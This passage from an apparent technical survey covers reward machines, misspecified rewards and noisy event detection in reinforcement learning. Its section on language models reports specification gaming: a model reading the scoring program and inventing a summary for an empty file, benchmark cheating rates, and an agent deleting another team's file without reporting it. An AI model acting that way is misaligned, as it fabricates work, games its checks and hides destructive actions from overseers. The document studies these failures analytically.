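Toro Icarte has also worked on a method that does not need a list of harms, though it makes no use of reward machines. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, a paper that he co-wrote and that appeared at a conference in 2022, propose that an agent should take account of how well others will be able to do after it has finished. They add a term to the agent's reward when the episode ends in state $s'$:

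$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the future return someone else could expect from a state, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively. On all earlier steps, the agent gets only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

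In the laptop example, the owner could do less after the robot's visit, so $V(s')$ would fall and the robot would lose reward, even though nobody wrote a rule about laptops. Variants of the formula use the worst case instead of the average, or count losses to others but not gains, which is closer to the usual idea of avoiding side effects.

The researchers tested the idea in a Minecraft-like grid where two agents each had to make a box and there was only one key to the factory. In the version where both agents acted at once, the first agent received a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward at every step. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent left with the key and the second could not finish, so their own rewards were −24 and −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's own reward by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent began to return it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded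 1/90, or about 0.011. Their own rewards were then −25 and −33. Above $\alpha_2 = 1$, the first agent let the second use the key first, and the rewards became −33 and −25, with the same total of −58.

Giving too much weight to other agents can be wasteful. In another version of the task, a high coefficient led the first agent to spend at least as much effort carrying extra materials to the factory as the next agent would have spent fetching them.

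This approach addresses omitted penalties much more directly than a reward machine does. Instead of listing harms, the designer must supply a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not attempted to show how to obtain one. If the distribution leaves out the laptop's owner, the penalty for that harm is missing again. They also warn that an agent may avoid ending its task to avoid the penalty, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Three of them, without Toro Icarte, later extended an existing method to avoid some harms to what people know or believe (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023, *Epistemic Side Effects*).

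### Working back to what the designer expected

Another approach treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan's 2024 paper *Expectation Alignment* begins with the designer's expectations, such as "visit this state" or "never visit that one". The designer writes a reward that would meet those expectations if the environment worked as the designer believes. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real environment violates one of those expectations.

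This definition helps explain why designers omit events. Someone who believes that a robot cannot jump onto a table has no reason to write a penalty for it. If the robot can jump, the reward is wrong, but the designer will not find the error by rereading it, because the reward is correct for the environment they have in mind.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward function is right both in the environment the designer imagines and in the real one. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed up the switches. Any reward that favours the switch the designer believes to be safe will send the agent to the unsafe state. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward machine that detected the event "safe state reached" would reward whichever switch led there. This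 is an advantage of rewarding outcomes, although the designer must still think of the outcome to reward.

Their algorithm uses the written reward and the designer's beliefs to find states that no optimal policy would visit, which might be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy would visit, which might be goals. It then searches the real environment for a policy that avoids all the states that might be forbidden and reaches all those that might be goals. If none exists, it queries the designer about the states that cause the conflict.

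In five kinds of grid world, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. The policies it returns cannot violate the expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers a single intended reward function, used no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. These results assume full knowledge of both the environment and the designer's beliefs about it, which is a demanding assumption outside a grid world. The method also does not cover plain coding errors in the reward, the kind a readable machine is best suited to expose.

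### Reward hacking in language models in 2026

Language models are now the most widely used systems trained by reinforcement learning, and their rewards often come from tests or from another model acting as a grader. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often such models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. Every leading model tested, most of them from 2025, did so at least sometimes in a majority of the eight settings built for the study. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent relative to the earlier model in the pair.

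In one setting that closely matches the omitted-event argument, the model had to complete several tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and invented a summary. A reward machine with the events "all answers submitted" and "format correct" would have given that run full reward.

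Telling the models not to use a particular exploit reduced the rate for all but one of them, but the overall rate did not reach zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because developers will not know every exploit in advance. The designer of a reward machine has the same problem when choosing events.

Newer models cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently get the rate very low on tests like these, but the scores alone do not show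 which training methods made the difference.

Faisal also describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A reward machine could cover this case if someone had thought of it, because a computer can log deletions reliably. The machine could withhold the reward unless the event "owner agreed" came before "shared file deleted". The invented summary is harder to cover because a log can't record whether a summary is faithful to the article. A person or another model has to judge that, and an agent can earn the reward by fooling the judge.

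## What happens when events are misread or the machine is learned?

A reward machine can be correct and easy to read and still give the wrong reward, because it relies on separate event detectors, which can make mistakes. In the 2022 paper, Toro Icarte and his co-authors assumed perfect detectors, which they admit is unrealistic in many real problems. They add that even if a designer knows how often a detector fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next.

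### A correct machine with a faulty detector

According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a reward machine assigns no rewards in an environment until someone connects it to a labelling function, which detects events. The same machine therefore defines a different reward function when it is connected to a different labelling function.

Suppose the coffee detector is a neural network that also responds to empty cups. The reward machine's diagram is still correct and a reviewer would approve it, but the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering an empty cup. The reward is misspecified because of an error in the network's weights, and nobody can find that error by reading the weights.

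The machine's memory also makes errors last. If the coffee detector has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps without coffee is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. After one false alarm, the machine is in $u_1$, and the robot can collect the reward by entering the office without coffee.

One response is to remove the separate detector. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that users must build a labelling function for each environment and task. Each arrow in their machines instead carries a formula about the raw observation. This keeps the whole reward readable if the observation consists of quantities like positions and speeds, but a formula about the pixels of a camera image would probably be no easier to check than a network. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments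 for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes an agent that learns the labelling function from the states and rewards it observes. This saves the user work, but the learned function can be any neural network that outputs a probability for each event.

### Acting when events are uncertain

Toro Icarte co-authored the most direct response to the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study an agent that has a reward machine but no access to the true labelling function. It has only an "abstraction model", which is any imperfect source of information about events, such as a sensor or a trained network. They prove that the task is equivalent to a standard problem with hidden information, in which the agent is unsure of the environment state $s$ and the machine state $u$. They then compare three ways of estimating $u$:

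- *Naive* treats the model's best guess about each event as fact and moves the machine accordingly. One wrong guess can make every later estimate wrong.
- *Independent belief updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state. If $\tilde u_{t-1}(u')$ is the previous probability of state $u'$ and $M_t(\sigma)$ is the model's probability for the set of events $\sigma$, the new probability is
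$$\tilde u_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u',\sigma) = u]\; \tilde u_{t-1}(u')\, M_t(\sigma).$$
- *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) predicts the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network. It can therefore learn that repeated readings of the same thing share the same error.

Their running example is a mining robot that earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it estimates the chance that each square holds gold. For one nearby square the estimate is 0.6, but the square holds pyrite. The Naive method treats any estimate of at least 0.5 as gold, so the robot typically digs there, goes straight to the depot and earns nothing.

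IBU overestimates the probability that the robot has found gold when it digs in one place repeatedly. Suppose a square's estimated probability of containing gold is 0.3. The formula treats each dig as a new, independent chance of gold, so after $k$ digs it gives a probability of $1 - 0.7^k$. But either every dig there yields gold or none does, so the probability should stay at 0.3.

| Digs at the same square | IBU's probability of having gold | Correct probability |
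|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Three digs at three unrelated squares, each with an estimate of 0.3, really would give 0.66. In this small example, Li and colleagues implemented TDM as IBU, except that it updates the estimate only on the first dig at each square. The robot then learned to try several squares before going to the depot.

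They also tested three larger simulated domains. In Traffic Light, the agent drives to collect a package and bring it home, and gets a delayed penalty for running a red light. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light if it reverses through the junction. In Kitchen, the agent has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but cannot see whether they are done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, an instruction names one of 18 possible colours, and a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal.

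| Domain | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several places |
| Traffic Light | often reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

The Kitchen failure has the same cause as the repeated digging. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. IBU treats every step outside the kitchen as another independent chance that the chore is done, so after ten steps it gives each chore a probability of $1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.98$ of being done, and the agent has no reason to go in.

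Over eight runs per domain, TDM learned about as fast and as well as an agent with the true labelling function. An agent that had memory but did not use the machine's structure made little progress in any domain. Outside the gold mine, however, Li and colleagues trained the abstraction models on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes per domain, and TDM's model also needed the true machine state at each step. They warn that some transitions may be too rare in practice to provide enough examples. Naive and IBU can use a general model instead. In Traffic Light, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special training, was nearly as useful to them as a purpose-built network.

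Throughout training, the rewards came from the true events. The robot that dug ten times in one place received no extra reward for it, and the car that reversed through a red light still received the penalty. These failures came from the agent's estimate of its own progress, not from the reward, so they are not reward hacking.

### When estimated events set the reward

If the estimated events also determine the reward, an agent can exploit the same error. Suppose the mining robot's reward at the depot were its estimated probability of having gold. With IBU, one dig at the 0.3 square would earn 0.3 and ten digs would earn 0.97. With a discount factor of 0.99, the nine extra digs would reduce the 0.97 only to about 0.89. Digging repeatedly in the same place would then score well on the computed reward, though it would bring no more gold to the depot.

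*RM-VLM* computes rewards from estimated events. A language model writes the machine, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text, estimates which events are true in each image. The reward at each step is the change in the total reward that the machine is expected to have given so far, based on those estimates. The method includes some protection against misreadings. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, the machine includes that condition, so a false report of an open drawer cannot complete the task early. The method also corrects for how often the vision-language model misses each event or reports it when it has not happened, but someone has to measure those rates on correctly labelled examples. In all three test domains, agents succeeded more often than with earlier rewards from vision-language models. The correction treats errors in successive images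 as independent, although a reflection that looks like an open drawer could cause the same error in every image.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, also train on estimated events. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, so the agent's reward at each step is

$$\big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde u_t(u_A)\big) - \big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde u_t(u_R)\big),$$

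where $u_A$ and $u_R$ are the machine states for success and failure. A rise in the estimated probability of success earns reward whether or not the robot has made progress.

Their coffee example shows how easily such an estimate can rise. The sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, so false alarms from the other 106 are common, and the chance that a detection is real is

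$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65.$$

If the robot then pushes against a wall for two steps and gets the same reading from the same square, the estimate rises to 0.96 with no new evidence. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which their method shares with IBU, but say it had little effect in their experiments. An agent might exploit it more if it trained for longer or in an environment where repeated readings were easier to get. Researchers have also studied how well agents with reward machines withstand deliberate interference with event detection.

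### Learning the machine from experience

A designer can also avoid writing the machine. In 2019, Toro Icarte and several colleagues proposed that an agent could learn one from its own experience. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues developed the method further in a longer paper, *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2023. They aimed to give an agent useful memory when it cannot observe everything relevant.

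In the paper's main example, an agent moves between three rooms and a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1. The paper shows three machines that give exactly this reward. One has no useful memory. Another has three states, which are enough for an optimal policy. The last has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room.

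The method prefers the four-state machine because it looks for the machine that best predicts which events come next. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the machine's state at step $t$ of recorded run $i$, and let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the set of events at that step. $N_{u,\sigma}$ collects every set of events that came next anywhere in the data when the machine was in state $u$ and had just read $\sigma$. The method minimises

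$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log \left|N_{x_{i,t},\,\sigma_{i,t}}\right|.$$

The penalty for a step is zero if only one continuation has ever followed it, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if two different ones have. A machine without memory must allow for both a cookie and no cookie whenever the agent enters the green room. A machine whose state records that the agent found the blue room empty can rule one of these out.

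The user still has to supply the events, the labelling function and a maximum number of machine states. The environment has to supply the reward, so somebody has already written a reward function. The search ignores rewards and chooses the machine's states and transitions by prediction alone. The method then sets each reward to the average the agent received in that situation. As the agent explores, it learns a new machine whenever it sees a continuation that the current one did not allow for. If it adopts the new machine, it relearns its policy from scratch.

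In the cookie task and two similar ones, agents that learned a machine this way outperformed four standard deep learning methods. This is good evidence that a learned machine can provide memory, but the learning procedure uses no information about what the designer wanted. In CoastRunners, for example, a learned machine would correctly record that hitting targets earns points. A person might spot the problem in the diagram, but only by comparing it with the designer's intention, which is not in the data. The states are also easy to misread as stages of the intended task, though some only represent facts about the environment, such as the cookie's location.

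Methods that look for the smallest reward machine can omit a requirement. Parac and colleagues imagine an office that the robot can reach only after visiting the coffee machine. Their method would learn a reward machine that requires only reaching the office, since that fits every run in the data. If someone later opened a second door, the reward machine would still reward the robot for reaching the office without coffee.

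### Learning from misread events

Misread events make a machine harder to learn because the data then contain runs that did not happen as recorded. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM to handle this, and the same team extended the method in 2026. Prob-IRM converts each sensor reading into a probability, then draws several possible versions of each run from those probabilities. A logic-based learning program searches for a short machine that explains most of these versions, with a penalty for each one it fails to explain. It can therefore ignore an unlikely version instead of adding a state to accommodate it.

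The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, perhaps because a person is watching. This is a large assumption when the concern is misspecification, because the designer's problem is largely the lack of a reliable way to judge success.

The 2024 experiments used the office world and added noise only to the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find. Their detections were correct 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time. Agents that learned their machines generally did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, except on the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the A-to-D patrol. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the method was reliable only if detections were correct at least about 75 percent of the time, and at 50 percent it did not finish within 24 hours.

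In the 2026 paper, Parac and colleagues replaced the tables of estimates with neural networks, added the world of moving coloured balls and tested sensor accuracies of 100, 90 and 80 percent. Prob-IRM solved every task at every level except the patrol at 80 percent, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier learner that treated every reading as correct did well in the office with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. Longer tasks remained difficult at 80 percent, where agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. The chance of five correct detections in a row is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so the learner sees few error-free examples of success.

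When all the coffee task's sensors were noisy, the learned machine performed better than the handwritten one, even though the handwritten one described the task correctly. With the handwritten machine, small chances of a false "coffee" followed by a false "office" built up over an episode until the agent wrongly concluded that the task was over. The learned machine happened to build up this error more slowly.

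In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Agents with either machine learned suboptimal policies. The classifiers' average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee and 0.72 for the office. It was lowest, at 0.59, for decorations, the only event in the task that represents harm.
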